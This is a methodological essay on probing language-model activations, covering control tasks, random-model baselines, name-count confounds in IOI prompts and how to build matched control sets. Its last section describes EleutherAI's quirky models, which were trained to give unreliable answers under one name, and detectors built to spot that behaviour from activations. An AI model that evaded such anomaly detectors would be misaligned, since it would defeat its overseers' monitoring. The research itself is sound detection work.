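Pimentel and colleagues object to control tasks for another reason. The best solution to a control task is a lookup table, so selectivity penalizes probes that memorize well, even though memorizing words is part of knowing a language. They prefer a control function, which reduces an activation to simpler content, and they measure how much information about the label is lost. If the control function returns the counts, the loss equals the I(Y;R|S) defined above.

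Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, argue that control tasks do not apply to their probes. They trained linear probes to predict how many times a given letter occurs in a word, and no word appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets, so memorizing the training words would not help a probe at test time. They are right about memorization. Hewitt and Liang, in the original account of control tasks, note that a probe can beat chance on a control task only for words it saw in training. With no shared words, control accuracy is at chance by design and the check is uninformative.

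Testing a probe on words that were not in its training set prevents it from succeeding by memorizing the answer for each word. The probe could still learn patterns that hold across both sets, such as the tendency of longer words to contain more copies of any given letter.

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, held out names by keeping all prompts with the same pair of names in the same fold. This defeats rules tied to particular names, such as the one that could recover name order from the eight prompts in TransformerLens' tutorial. It doesn't rule out a count of distinct names, because that works for any names.

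Holding out templates is a stricter test. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models assign blame, tested each probe on a type of scenario absent from its training data. Such a test might rule out a cue tied to the length of one template, but it would not rule out the number of distinct names, because that number does not depend on the template.

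The choice of prompts can protect against counting shortcuts better than the split does. In one of the IOI examples from He and colleagues, Lisa and Jane go to the store, Jane waits, and Lisa gives someone the ring. Each name occurs twice, so counting mentions cannot identify Jane as the recipient.

### Input embeddings and untrained models

Another common baseline is a probe on the model's input embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. If the probe fails there and succeeds at a later layer, the model must have computed something in between. But this baseline can be uninformative, depending on which token the probe reads. When all prompts end in "to" and have the same length, the input vector at the last token is identical for every prompt, so no probe can do better than an AUROC of 0.5. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), a study of video-language models, includes a baseline of this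 kind that scores exactly 0.500 by construction, and warns against using such a result as evidence on its own because the score is guaranteed in advance.

Averaging the input embeddings over the whole prompt includes every word, but for prompts that share a sentence, a linear rule on the average is a linear rule on word counts. It therefore fails to separate IOI from ABC prompts, just as raw word counts do. An AUROC of 0.5 at the input and 1.0 at layer 8 does not show that the label is absent from the text. The model has computed something by layer 8, but it may be only whether a name repeats, which a one-line script can check.

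A further control is to repeat the whole analysis, including the probes, on an untrained model with the same architecture but random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this comparison as a null hypothesis. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard analyses found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead fish. In the paper's demonstration, a simple probe on a randomly initialized BERT, an early Google language model, predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance.

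Random networks do this because they pass on part of their input. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports scores of 0.60 to 0.68 for features found in three untrained models, against 0.76 to 0.84 for the trained versions. It attributes the untrained models' scores to similarities between input embeddings that survive random projection. An untrained model is therefore a stronger baseline than random numbers. *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (Bei, Chun and colleagues, 2026) reports 94% for a probe on BERT's vectors for a novel and 47% for a probe on random vectors. Random vectors contain no information about the text, so a list of parts of speech might beat them too. The paper leaves that baseline to future work.

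For IOI and ABC prompts, a linear probe on an untrained transformer probably does badly. With the usual small starting weights, the attention heads spread their attention almost evenly and produce something close to an average of the input, and the probe cannot detect a repeated name from that average. (Normalization between layers could expose some of the repetition, much as rescaling does in TF-IDF.) A probe on a trained model would then score much higher. That difference would show that training made the classes easier to read, but not whether the probe detects the repetition or the answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists this kind of gap, between the quantity a study measures and the claim it makes, as a failure separate from ordinary statistical error.

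### A classifier built from the surface difference

All of these checks test whether the probe could have succeeded without any real signal, or whether the model's training made a difference. None of them measures how well a classifier could do from the text alone, which Braun also requires. Braun's setting is benchmark contamination, where a probe is used to distinguish test questions that were in a model's training data from those that were not. Because the label there marks a difference between two sets of texts, Braun calls for both a control task with random labels and the strongest possible classifier based on surface differences between the sets.

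Braun's own baseline combines four kinds of input:

- the average of the input embeddings
- weighted counts of short character sequences
- simple statistics such as token count, type-token ratio and average word length
- the probabilities that a different, uncontaminated model assigns to the text

This list is demanding, but it omits the number of distinct names, which is enough on its own to separate IOI from ABC prompts. The type-token ratio comes closest, but no single threshold on it separates the two classes once the templates vary. The "strongest" baseline has to be the strongest for the sets at hand, so whoever builds it has to know how the two classes were made.

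Adding features can weaken a baseline when there are only a few hundred prompts, although in principle extra information never hurts a classifier. In simulations without any contamination, Braun raised the number of control features from 96 to 1,200. The baseline's accuracy fell from 65.2% to 57.0%, because a classifier with more inputs needs more data to find the right combination. This widened the probe's lead over the baseline, and a test based on the largest lead at any layer wrongly reported contamination in 98.8% of runs, up from 3.0%. The count classifier should therefore be a separate baseline rather than part of one with thousands of word features.

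### Repetition as a finding

A model cannot use the repetition of a name unless it represents the repetition somewhere. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues described, several groups of attention heads detect the repeated name and pass that information on. If a probe at the last token detects that a name has occurred twice, it has found a result of that computation, even though a script could have obtained the same fact from the text.

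Usable information supports the reply. On new names, a linear rule on raw word counts or averaged embeddings does no better than chance at telling IOI from ABC. If a linear probe on the activations is perfect, the model has compared the names and put the result in a form that a linear rule can read. In Hewitt and colleagues' terms, the model has done useful work. The count classifier does not contradict this, because whoever wrote it compared the names in advance and gave it the answer as an input.

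The conclusion holds only if the researcher claims repetition and nothing more. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) measures how much more strongly an individual model component responds to the second occurrence of a name than to the first, then subtracts the same difference for common nouns. One set of prompts mixes names and nouns in random order, and another consists of six short passages in which a name and a noun both recur. The subtraction is needed because a component may respond to any repeated word, not just to repeated names. IOI and ABC prompts cannot distinguish these cases because the two classes differ only in whether a name repeats.

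These templates also cannot separate "some name occurs twice" from "there are only two people", because the two are equivalent in them. The three-friend prompts from the study of Mamba do separate them, because a name repeats even though there are three people. A claim about the indirect object itself requires prompts in which the counts stay the same while the answer changes. Testing whether the model uses what the probe finds requires interventions.

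## Building a control set in which counts carry no information

An experimenter balances the counts by pairing every prompt in one class with a prompt in the other class that has the same counts. A classifier that scores above chance on complete pairs must then be using something other than the counts. A single overlooked cue can spoil such a set, so it helps to build it in a fixed order.

### The procedure

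1. State the relation to be tested in one sentence, for example "Was the person who gives the drink named earlier in the prompt?"
2. List the surface cues that could reveal the label: tokens, name tokens, distinct names, repeats, individual words, which name fills which slot, and where each mention falls.
3. Write prompts in pairs that share these cues and differ in the relation. Rearranging the same words is the safest method, because it cannot change any count of words.
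4. Run every prompt through the tokenizer of every model in the study and compare the lengths within each pair.
5. Cross names, templates and objects with the label, so that each of them appears equally often in both classes.
6. Put whole pairs into either the training set or the test set. If a filter removes one prompt, remove its partner too.
7. Train text-only baselines on the same split as the activation probe.
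8. If a baseline still beats chance, find the cue it uses, rewrite the prompts and start again from step 3.

The crossing in step 5 can be approximate if the researcher calculates how accurate a shortcut based on the leftover imbalance would be. He et al. tested verb agreement with prompts such as "The judge by the street", where the verb must agree with "judge" and not the closer noun. A classifier could use the number of the closer noun instead, but the two nouns differ in number in 966 of the 2,000 prompts, so this shortcut is right only 51.7% of the time. A second set in the same paper contains 462 IOI prompts in which the recipient is always the second name, so a rule that always picks the second name would get all of them right. He et al. used this set to find which directions in the model's output weights matter, not to train a probe.

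### The Mary, John and Paul pair

Two prompts are enough to show how the method works:

| Prompt | Was the giver named before? |
|---|---|
| Mary and John went in. Paul waved. John gave a drink to | yes |
| Mary and John went in. John waved. Paul gave a drink to | no |

If every word is one token, each prompt has 14 tokens, including the two periods. The prompts differ only in the order of the names at positions 7 and 10. Both have four name tokens and three distinct names, and the most frequent name appears twice, so s = (14, 4, 3, 2). The label covers only the giver, and the recipient of the drink is left unspecified in both prompts.

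The prompts stay equal in length even if a name takes more than one token. If "John" took two tokens, both prompts would grow by two, because John occurs twice in each. Only the word "waved" would shift between the prompts, by one position. The two swapped names both follow a period and a space, so a tokenizer will normally split them the same way in either slot. Running the tokenizer is still worthwhile, since it also catches stray spaces and typing errors.

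As with matched ABBA and BABA prompts, a count rule must give both prompts the same label. On 200 complete pairs, it therefore gets 200 of 400 prompts right, with no sampling error, and its AUROC is exactly 0.5. The same holds for rules based on single-word counts, TF-IDF on single words, the type-token ratio or the number of characters, because these all depend only on the words a prompt contains.

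### Keeping pairs together

The guarantee holds only for complete pairs. Suppose a researcher shuffles the 400 prompts individually, puts 80% of them in the training set, and trains a classifier that memorizes word counts. Suppose also that no two pairs contain the same words. For about four-fifths of the test prompts, the partner is in the training set. The classifier finds this partner, an exact match with the opposite label, and gets the test prompt wrong. It can only guess on the remaining fifth, so its expected accuracy is

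0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%

A score this far below chance is also a leak. Reversing the predictions would give a score of 90%, even though the words contain no information about the label. A linear probe can have a milder form of the same problem when the two prompts in a pair produce similar activations, and this may make a real signal look weaker than it is.

The remedy is to split the data by pair. As described earlier, He and colleagues did this for pairs of names. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) used one correct and one incorrect answer to each question and kept both in the same fold. Some questions occurred more than once in the source data, so Lu treated identical questions as one group.

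A score below 50% is a reason to check the split, but it can have other causes. He et al. grouped the folds by shared noun, yet they report 43% accuracy for a probe on an untrained model in one of their agreement sets, and the stored runs do not show why.

### Crossing the names

The pair about Mary, John and Paul still has a weakness if the experimenter uses it alone. "John gave" occurs only in the first prompt and "Paul gave" only in the second, so a classifier that counts pairs of adjacent words can separate them. Exchanging John and Paul throughout produces a second pair, and the four prompts together form a block:

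| Names in order | Was the giver named before? |
|---|---|
| Mary, John, Paul, John | yes |
| Mary, John, John, Paul | no |
| Mary, Paul, John, Paul | yes |
| Mary, Paul, Paul, John | no |

Each name now fills each slot equally often in the two classes, so a linear rule on names and slots fails, as it did for name order. Counting phrases of up to three words does not help either. For example, "Paul waved. John" and "John waved. Paul" each occur once in each class.

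Four words are enough, because "John went in. Paul" contains both the second and the third name. A rule based on such phrases fails when tested on names that were not in the training set.

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) applied the same principle to ordinary IOI prompts. For every template and pair of names, they balanced which name repeats and which is the answer, so neither a name's identity nor its place in the first clause determines the answer.

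### What position still gives away

Counts record how often a name occurs but not where. John's second mention is at position 10 in the "yes" prompt and position 7 in the "no" prompt. A probe at the last token could separate the classes by how recently a name was repeated, without representing who gave the drink.

Filler words can make the position of the second mention a weaker cue. Three extra words are added to each prompt, early in half of the pairs ("went in together at noon") and late in the other half ("a drink of cold water"). All prompts then have 17 tokens, and the second mention is at position 13 or 10 in the "yes" prompts and at position 10 or 7 in the "no" prompts. Position alone then gives the right label at most 75% of the time.

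Another cue is harder to remove. The first sentence introduces two people, so

distinct names = 2 + (1 if the person who waves is new) + (1 if the giver is new)

This total is 3 in every prompt, so exactly one of the two people is new. "The giver was named before" and "the person who waves is new" are therefore true of the same prompts, and a probe with perfect accuracy could be detecting either. Balancing the counts causes this problem, because a repeat removed from the giver's slot has to be added elsewhere. With two bystanders instead of one, whether a particular bystander is new predicts the label only 75% of the time, but the two together still determine it.

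A probe can also read position easily from a model that hasn't been trained. The closest published match to the Mary, John and Paul pair is the IOI set that He and colleagues used for their probes. They combined 22 names and eight objects into 2,000 prompts like the one in which Jane waits and Lisa gives the ring. For each pair of names they swapped the two roles, so both versions contain the same tokens. The probe had to tell whether the recipient was the first or the second person introduced. It was 92.8% accurate on the untrained version of Pythia-6.9B.

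They conclude that learning cannot fully explain the probe's early success. The order of the names may be part of the reason. If each pair of names always appears in the same order and individual names recur in other pairs, a linear rule on names and slots can learn which names tend to come first. Including every pair in both orders, as well as swapping the roles, would remove this cue.

### Matching when the words have to differ

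Some relations cannot be reversed by rearranging words. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026) used questions about who stands where. One prompt places Alice to the left of Bob, asks who is on the left, and offers both names as answers. Its partner replaces "left of" with "right of", which changes the correct answer to Bob. A control keeps the original relation and renames the two people Clara and David, to measure how much the activations change when only the names do.

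Eliasof kept a pair only if both versions had the same total number of tokens and the same number of tokens in each answer. Checking this separately for each tokenizer left 30 pairs for Pythia-2.8B and 20 for Qwen2.5-7B. Exact token matching removes length as a cue, but the words still differ, so a rule that checks for "right of" can distinguish the two versions. The comparison with the renamed version is also imperfect, because Eliasof's measure contrasts the correct answer with the wrong one, and only the reversal changes which answer is correct.

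Experimenters may also need different names in the two classes. Nayeem and Rafiei wanted to compare single-token names with names that take two or three tokens, so they could not match on token count. Instead, they matched names on frequency, number of letters, strength of association with a demographic group, and a few spelling features. They built 200 pairs from nearly half a million names, using 100 pairs to choose their settings, including the layer to read, and the other 100 for evaluation.

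Matching can control only for properties that someone has measured. Nayeem and Rafiei point out that nobody knows how often each name occurred in a model's training data, and that frequency could affect both the tokenizer and the activations. Exact pairs such as the one about Mary, John and Paul avoid the problem, because each name occurs equally often in both classes.

### Trimming data that someone else wrote

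An experimenter cannot design the pairs when the label depends on what a model writes. Lu asked whether probes for correct answers detect correctness or the model's judgement of its answer. The informative cases are correct answers that the model judges wrong when asked, and wrong answers that it judges correct. These two classes can differ in length, so a probe might separate them by length alone.

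Lu grouped the responses by token count, including the question's tokens, and matched the two classes within each group. From several possible groupings, Lu chose the one that brought the AUROC of length alone closest to 0.5, breaking ties in favor of the one that kept more data. Lu did this for eight sets of responses, from four models that each answered math problems and questions about film actors. The matched sets contained 154 to 586 responses each and kept 17.8% to 81.1% of the original responses. In total, 2,830 of 9,296 responses remained.

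Four of the sets show where the losses came from. The length gap is the difference between the average lengths of the two classes, measured in standard deviations and without its sign:

| Set | Responses before | Smaller class | Responses kept | Length gap before | Length gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, math | 1,273 | 358 | 468 | 1.22 | 0.00 |
| OLMo-3-7B, math | 325 | 104 | 154 | 1.08 | 0.08 |
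| Llama-3.1-8B, films | 2,146 | 293 | 586 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, math | 1,887 | 168 | 336 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

In five of the eight sets, including those in the last two rows, the number of responses kept is exactly twice the size of the smaller class. Nearly all of the loss in those sets came from making the classes equal in size. Qwen2.5-7B's math responses had almost no length gap before matching, yet 82% of them were dropped. Length mattered more for Llama-3.1-8B on math, where equalizing the classes alone would have left 716 responses and matching kept 468.

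An AUROC near 0.5 is a weaker guarantee than equal lengths, as the earlier example with one-token and two-token names showed. Matching within groups of similar length limits this problem, because the classes' lengths can then differ only inside a group. A researcher can check for remaining differences by training a classifier that uses only length and can apply more than one threshold.

Balancing several quantities at once takes more work. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B on facts about one set of people and then on facts about another, and tested whether a probe could predict from the activations which set a person belonged to. They replaced the real names with invented ones that all had the same number of tokens, so the probe could not use name length. But activations from the two stages differed in other simple ways, such as the overall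 size of the vector.

To remove these differences, they balanced six statistics of the activations jointly. They divided the range of each statistic into bins to form six-dimensional cells, then discarded prompts until every cell had equally many from each stage. With 15 bins per statistic, there are 15⁶ (about 11.4 million) cells for 12,800 training prompts, so most cells must be empty, and any cell with prompts from only one stage loses all of them. Balancing a long list of text counts this way would cause the same problem.

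A probe trained on less data usually does worse, whether or not the discarded prompts contained a shortcut, so a drop in accuracy after balancing is not enough to show that the probe relied on one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore trained another probe on a random subset the same size as the balanced set. Balancing lowered accuracy more than random removal did at only two of the last ten token positions. They repeated the test with seven statistics of the model's output, such as its confidence, and found a larger effect at the same two positions.

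They balanced only the training data and tested every probe on the same unbalanced prompts. In a balanced training set, the cue alone does not help fit the labels. Only a balanced test set guarantees that a rule based on the cue alone scores 50%, so a control set for counts should be balanced in both its training and test data.

### How close to 50% is "at chance"

A count rule scores exactly 50% on complete pairs, but a probe without any real signal will land somewhere near 50%. For n independent prompts and a true accuracy of p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.5, about 95% of results fall within 98/√n percentage points of 50%:

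| Independent prompts | 95% range around 50% |
|---|---|
| 100 | ± 9.8 points |
| 400 | ± 4.9 points |
| 800 | ± 3.5 points |
| 2,000 | ± 2.2 points |
| 10,000 | ± 1.0 point |

A score of 53% on 400 prompts is compatible with chance, but also with a weak signal that would give 56% on a larger set. Narrowing the margin of error to ±2 points takes about 2,400 prompts. For an AUROC with 200 positives and 200 negatives, the margin is about ±0.057.

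The two prompts in a pair are not independent, so it is safer to use the number of pairs as the sample size. Suppose a probe with no signal always gives the two prompts opposite labels. It gets both right or both wrong, so its score on 200 pairs varies as much as the score from 200 coin tosses, and the range widens to ± 6.9 points. If it always gives them the same label, it scores exactly 50%, as a count rule does.

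Reusing templates can reduce the effective sample size further. Suppose 400 prompts come from 20 templates with 20 prompts each, and a probe's successes on prompts from the same template have a correlation of 0.1. The set is then equivalent to 400/(1 + 19 × 0.1) ≈ 138 independent prompts, and the range is ± 8.3 points.

Dahiya and Blondin account for variation between templates in their main experiments by resampling templates first and then prompts within each template. They had only three or four groups of templates, too few to estimate this variation reliably, so they also report intervals that treat only the prompts as a source of uncertainty.

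Trying many layers makes an accidental success more likely. If a probe has no signal and the results for 12 layers are independent, there is a 26% chance that at least one exceeds the upper end of the 95% range. The true figure is lower because neighboring layers usually give similar results. Choosing the layer on separate data, as Nayeem and Rafiei did, avoids the problem.

### Replacing the repeated name

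Changing one word is a quicker test than building a whole set. Dahiya and Blondin studied a stage early in training when Pythia models do worse than chance on IOI because they tend to predict the repeated name. Pythia-160M does worst at step 2,000 of 143,000, where it ranked the right name above the repeated one on only 30.9% of 800 prompts.

They then replaced the second mention of the repeated name with a third name, for example changing "John gave a drink to" to "Paul gave a drink to", and left every other token in place. The figure rose from 30.9% to 50.4%. The repeated name's logit fell by 0.681 and the right name's rose by 0.152, so the right name's logit rose by 0.833 relative to the repeated name's.

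The edited prompt is an ABC prompt with no single right answer, so the 50.4% is not a success rate in the usual sense. A model with no preference between Mary and John would rank Mary higher about half the time, and 50.4% is well within the range expected by chance for 800 prompts. The edit therefore removed the preference for John without making the model better at the task.

However, the edit both removed the repetition and changed a "John" near the end of the prompt to "Paul". The logit for John may have fallen because the model no longer detected a repeated name, or only because there was one fewer "John" to copy. Dahiya and Blondin acknowledge that the edit does not isolate repetition from the identity of the name.

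In one control, a different third name gave a very similar improvement, so the effect did not depend on one particular name. In the other, changing a nearby filler word had a much smaller effect, so editing just any word was not enough. Neither control removes a "John" while leaving a repetition in place. Writing "Mary gave a drink to" would do that, but it makes Mary the repeated name and changes the answer.

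The Mary, John and Paul pair separates the two changes by keeping two Johns and one Paul in both prompts. But this changes the question from what happens when a repetition disappears, which the single-token edit tests, to whether a classifier can tell where the repetition falls.

### Labels that cannot be balanced

Balance may be possible but leave too little data. In the experiment by Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi described earlier, GPT-2 small failed on 42 of the 45 prompts about "the keys" and on 19 of the other 255. A researcher could balance failures and successes on whether the object is "the keys" by keeping three of each from the first group and 19 of each from the second. That would leave only 44 of the 300 prompts and a range around chance of almost ±15 points, so collecting more prompts would be better than trimming the set.

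Matching prompts on a count cannot produce a control set when the label is itself that count, however much data is available. For example, IOI and ABC prompts never have the same number of distinct names, so matching on that number would discard every prompt.

Longer prompts do not get around this, because

extra mentions = name mentions − distinct names

where a name's extra mentions are all those after its first. If one class has an extra mention and the other has none, the classes must differ in the number of name mentions, the number of distinct names, or both. The experimenter can choose which. An ordinary IOI prompt has as many name mentions as an ABC prompt but fewer distinct names. The prompt in which Paul waves and John gives a drink has as many distinct names as an ABC prompt but one more mention.

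Researchers can use both kinds of prompt to rule out one of these counts at a time. For example, they could train a probe to separate ordinary IOI prompts from ABC prompts, then test it on three-person prompts with and without a repeat. The probe would fall to chance on the three-person prompts if it relied only on the number of distinct names, but it would still succeed if it detected any repeated name or counted repeats, because the repeat defines the label.

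The same limit applies to labels such as how many times a letter occurs in a word (used by Datta and colleagues) or whether a prompt mentions more than two people. A text-only classifier can predict these labels perfectly, however carefully the set is built. The researcher has to restrict the claim to the count itself or choose a relation that can change while the counts stay the same.

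## Name-prompt results that depended on surface cues

The templates guarantee that a counting rule scores perfectly on IOI and ABC prompts, so no experiment is needed to show this. No published study seems to have trained a count-only classifier on IOI prompts and then repeated the comparison on a surface-balanced set. Published results on name prompts have instead depended on cues that counting names would miss, such as the object in the sentence, the identity of the names or their order.

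### The prompts about "the keys"

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi looked for SAE features of GPT-2 small that behave differently when the model fails an IOI prompt. They generated 300 prompts from four templates, 29 first names, eight places and eight objects, including "a drink", "a book" and "the keys". For each of the 24,576 features at layer 8, they compared the average activation on the 61 failures with the average on the 239 successes.

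They measured the difference with Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread within the groups. After a correction for the number of tests, 146 features differed significantly, and 105 had an absolute d above 0.8, conventionally a large effect. Feature 17,491 had the largest, at 2.93, with an average activation of 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features with automatically written labels, describes it as a feature for cryptographic keys.

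The feature was almost inactive except on the 45 prompts in which someone hands over "the keys". GPT-2 small failed 42 of those (93.3%) and 19 of the other 255 (7.5%), so any feature that responds to the word, for whatever reason, would separate failures from successes about as well. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi had first taken the result to suggest that "keys" brings up cryptography and disrupts the search for the right name.

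The cue was a single word in the object slot, where researchers usually treat the words as interchangeable. Failure rates for the other seven objects ranged from 0% to 16.2%. Template mattered little, since accuracy on each one was within four points of the overall rate. Name counts could not have revealed the problem because they never vary in this set.

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi then tested the cryptography explanation with three controls. In the first, an ablation, they subtracted the feature's contribution from the residual stream at every token of the 45 prompts and had the model generate again. Accuracy should have risen if the feature caused the failures, but it fell from 6.7% to 4.4% (from three correct answers to two). Accuracy on the other 255 prompts did not change. So this feature, at this layer, does not cause the failures by itself. The cause could lie in an earlier layer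 or be spread across several features. The nine features ranked below it had a d between 2.66 and 2.90, so removing one feature may have left most of the "keys" signal in place.

Their second control, described earlier, compared the raw activations with the 100 strongest SAE features. The two predicted failure about equally well, although the SAE made the signal easier to name.

Finally, they generated four new sets of 300 prompts, for five random seeds in all. The failure rate on "keys" prompts stayed between 75.0% and 93.3%, so the effect of the word was stable, but the top feature varied. Feature 17,491 came first only with the original seed, while feature 7,536 came first twice and features 10,960 and 19,149 once each. The latter three were all in the original top ten. The original seed also had the lowest overall accuracy of the five (79.7%, against a mean of 83.3%) and the highest failure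 rate on "keys" prompts (93.3%, against a mean of 85.2%), so the headline contrast is somewhat larger than typical.

### What the word alone predicts

The published counts are enough to score a text-only rule that predicts failure whenever the object is "the keys":

| Object | Failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| "the keys" | 42 | 3 |
| any other | 19 | 236 |

The rule is right on 42 + 236 = 278 of the 300 prompts, or 92.7%, compared with 79.7% for always predicting success. For the AUROC, there are 61 × 239 = 14,579 pairs of one failure and one success. The rule ranks the failure higher in 42 × 236 = 9,912 of them and ties in 42 × 3 + 19 × 236 = 4,610, so

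AUROC = (9,912 + ½ × 4,610) / 14,579 ≈ 0.838

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi do not report these two scores, which were calculated from their counts. Both scores are in-sample, because they test the rule on the same prompts that suggested it, whereas the scores for the activations come from cross-validation. This probably gives the rule only a small advantage, because the rule involves choosing just one word, and the gap between 93.3% and 7.5% is far too wide to result from picking whichever of eight objects happened to show the largest gap by chance.

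| Input to the classifier | AUROC for predicting failure |
|---|---|
| Whether the object is "the keys" | 0.838 (in-sample) |
| Strongest SAE feature | 0.839 |
| 10 strongest features | 0.837 |
| 20 strongest features | 0.872 |
| 50 strongest features | 0.920 |
| 100 strongest features | 0.927 |
| All 24,576 features | 0.933 |
| Raw residual stream | 0.929 |

The strongest feature predicts failure no better than the phrase "the keys" does. It was active on 42 failures and three successes, the same counts as for the phrase. Adding the next nine features does not help, which suggests that all ten carry the same information. The scores for 20 to 100 features may be slightly too high, because the features seem to have been ranked using all 300 prompts, including those in the test folds. This does not affect the raw residual stream, which involves no feature selection.

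The activations contain information beyond this one word. GPT-2 small always output its most likely next token, so the prompt determines whether it fails, and the highest possible AUROC is 1. On Garg's scale, with the word's AUROC of 0.838 as the floor, the raw activations achieve (0.929 − 0.838)/(1 − 0.838), or about 56%, of the possible improvement.

Almost all of that gain has to come from the 19 failures with other objects, because they account for 4,484 of the rule's 4,610 ties. A classifier that kept the "keys" prompts at the top of the ranking would need an AUROC of about 0.80 on the other 255 prompts to reach 0.929 overall. Because those 255 prompts include only 19 failures, the margin of error on that 0.80 is roughly ±0.12.

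Much of that 0.80 might come from the rest of the text. A text-only classifier could also use the names, the place, the template and the differences among the other seven objects, but Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi did not include such a classifier in their comparison. The gap of 0.09 therefore measures what the activations add to one word, and they may add less to the whole prompt text.

When they repeated the feature analysis without the "keys" prompts, only five features differed significantly, down from 146, and the largest d fell by half to about 1.40. Part of the drop in the number of features was to be expected, because significance is harder to reach with 19 failures than with 61. The smaller sample does not explain the fall in the largest d, since extreme values are usually more common in small samples.

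The "keys" prompts may also explain why one feature fired more strongly on successes. Feature 10,036, which Neuronpedia labels as being about granting or offering something to others, averaged 2.75 on successes and 1.19 on failures. "Keys" prompts make up 42 of the 61 failures and only three of the successes, so any feature that happens to be weaker on them will look like a sign of success. The difference was not significant without those prompts, so it is weak evidence that detecting an act of giving helps GPT-2 small.

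### What counted as a failure

The scoring rule allows another explanation. GPT-2 small generated its answers freely, so a continuation such as "gave the keys to the driver" would count as a failure even though the model had not confused the two people. If many of the 42 failures were of this kind, a classifier that predicts them detects when the model is about to write something other than a name, which would provide little evidence about how the model identifies the indirect object.

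Comparing only the two names removes such failures, as it did on the MIB prompts. Munigety made that comparison with prompts built from 16 names, seven places and seven objects, and GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit on every prompt in the test batch, by 3.73 on average. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe their 79.7% as within the range that Wang and colleagues reported, but Wang and colleagues' 99.3% also comes from comparing the two names. Researchers who predict failures on IOI should therefore say which kind they mean.

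### Nine million prompts

Some ways of filling in the prompt templates are harder for a model than others, even when the test compares only the two names. The 2024 blog post *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* reports results for GPT-2 small on every prompt that the original BABA templates, names, places and objects can produce, about 9 million in all. The model gave the subject's name a higher logit than the correct name in 1.348% of them, or roughly 125,000 prompts.

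The errors were not spread evenly over the names. Many occurred when Lisa was the subject, and above all when Katie was the indirect object:

| Indirect object, with Lisa as the subject | Average logit difference | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Katie | 0.02 | 1.19 |
| Alicia | 0.20 | 1.07 |
| Michelle | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| Samantha | 0.23 | 1.11 |
| Lindsay | 0.28 | 0.94 |
| Everyone except Katie | 1.82 | 1.35 |

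If the logit differences roughly follow a normal distribution, GPT-2 small gets about half of the Lisa and Katie prompts wrong and about 9% of the other prompts with Lisa as the subject. Prompts with Lisa as the subject make up about 1% of all the prompts but, on the same assumption, about 7% of the errors.

A classifier trained to predict these errors could therefore gain accuracy by recognizing the name Lisa. A text-only baseline could do the same, so a probe for errors needs to be compared with a baseline that sees the names, and preferably tested on names that were not in the training set.

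The effect may be specific to the smallest model. The error rate was 0.044% for GPT-2 Medium and 0.064% for GPT-2 Large, and splitting the prompts by name, place or object revealed no clear pattern in either.

An error rate of 1.348% also means that a random set of 300 prompts would contain about four errors, too few to train a classifier. A batch of 50 would contain no errors about half the time, so a perfect score like Munigety's is compatible with the enumeration. The 20.3% failure rate on the 300 prompts with "the keys" among their objects is also compatible with it, because the enumeration does not record cases in which the model writes a word other than the two names.

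### Alice, Bob and their replacements

Names can be a stronger cue when each class always uses the same one. In December 2023, EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, published experiments on what it called quirky language models. It had trained them to answer as accurately as possible when a prompt began with "Alice:" and to follow an unreliable rule when it began with "Bob:". Detectors trained only on examples of the Alice behavior then had to recognize the Bob behavior from the model's internal activations. This task is a form of mechanistic anomaly detection, which aims to notice when a model produces its output in an unusual way. The detectors were trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones, and reached an average AUROC of 0.95.

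In a later post, EleutherAI pointed out that a detector could have solved this task perfectly by checking for the word "Alice" or "Bob". The team therefore replaced each name with a group of names. The training prompts used four names from the Alice group, and the test prompts used twelve others from that group and twelve from the Bob group. Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, learned the quirks on 12 sets of questions, but the team excluded two sets because the model had not learned to distinguish the groups well enough. Training questions came from the easiest quarter of each set and test questions from the hardest.

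The team first tried its original method on the new prompts, training probes to predict the model's answers to Alice's easy questions and then looking for unusual combinations of probe outputs. Performance was significantly worse, although the added names made the problem harder only for some sets of questions. The team had expected the new names to make little difference, because a good probe for the answer should ignore who is named in the prompt. Since the method was the same, the drop in performance is the best evidence that the fixed names had helped the earlier detectors.

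Several new detectors did better. The best one that needed only the training prompts had an average AUROC of 0.871. It used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation lies from the average training activation and gives more weight to directions in which the training activations vary little. A detector that could also use the unlabeled test prompts as a group reached 0.936. The detectors and the selection of question sets had also changed, so the difference between either figure and the earlier 0.95 does not isolate the effect of changing the names.

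The Mahalanobis detector's scores, which averaged 0.871, also varied widely across the ten sets. It scored between 0.988 and 1 on seven of them, including addition and questions about city populations, so it must have averaged less than 0.6 on the other three. One of those three, a set of science questions, had a separate problem, because more than 95% of the correct answers were "true" in the training data and more than 95% were "false" in the test data.

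The near-perfect scores rule out the version of the shortcut in which the detector learns only the four training names. Such a detector could not tell the two groups apart, because all 24 test names would be equally new to it. The detector could still be using whatever the names in a group have in common, including what the model learned about each group during its own training.

EleutherAI also scored the detectors separately on questions where the Alice and Bob rules give the same answer and on questions where they differ. The Mahalanobis detector's average AUROC was 0.866 when the answers agreed and 0.856 when they differed. If it had relied on odd answers, it should have done worse when the answers agreed. It must mostly be detecting either which group the name belongs to or a way of answering that the name triggers.

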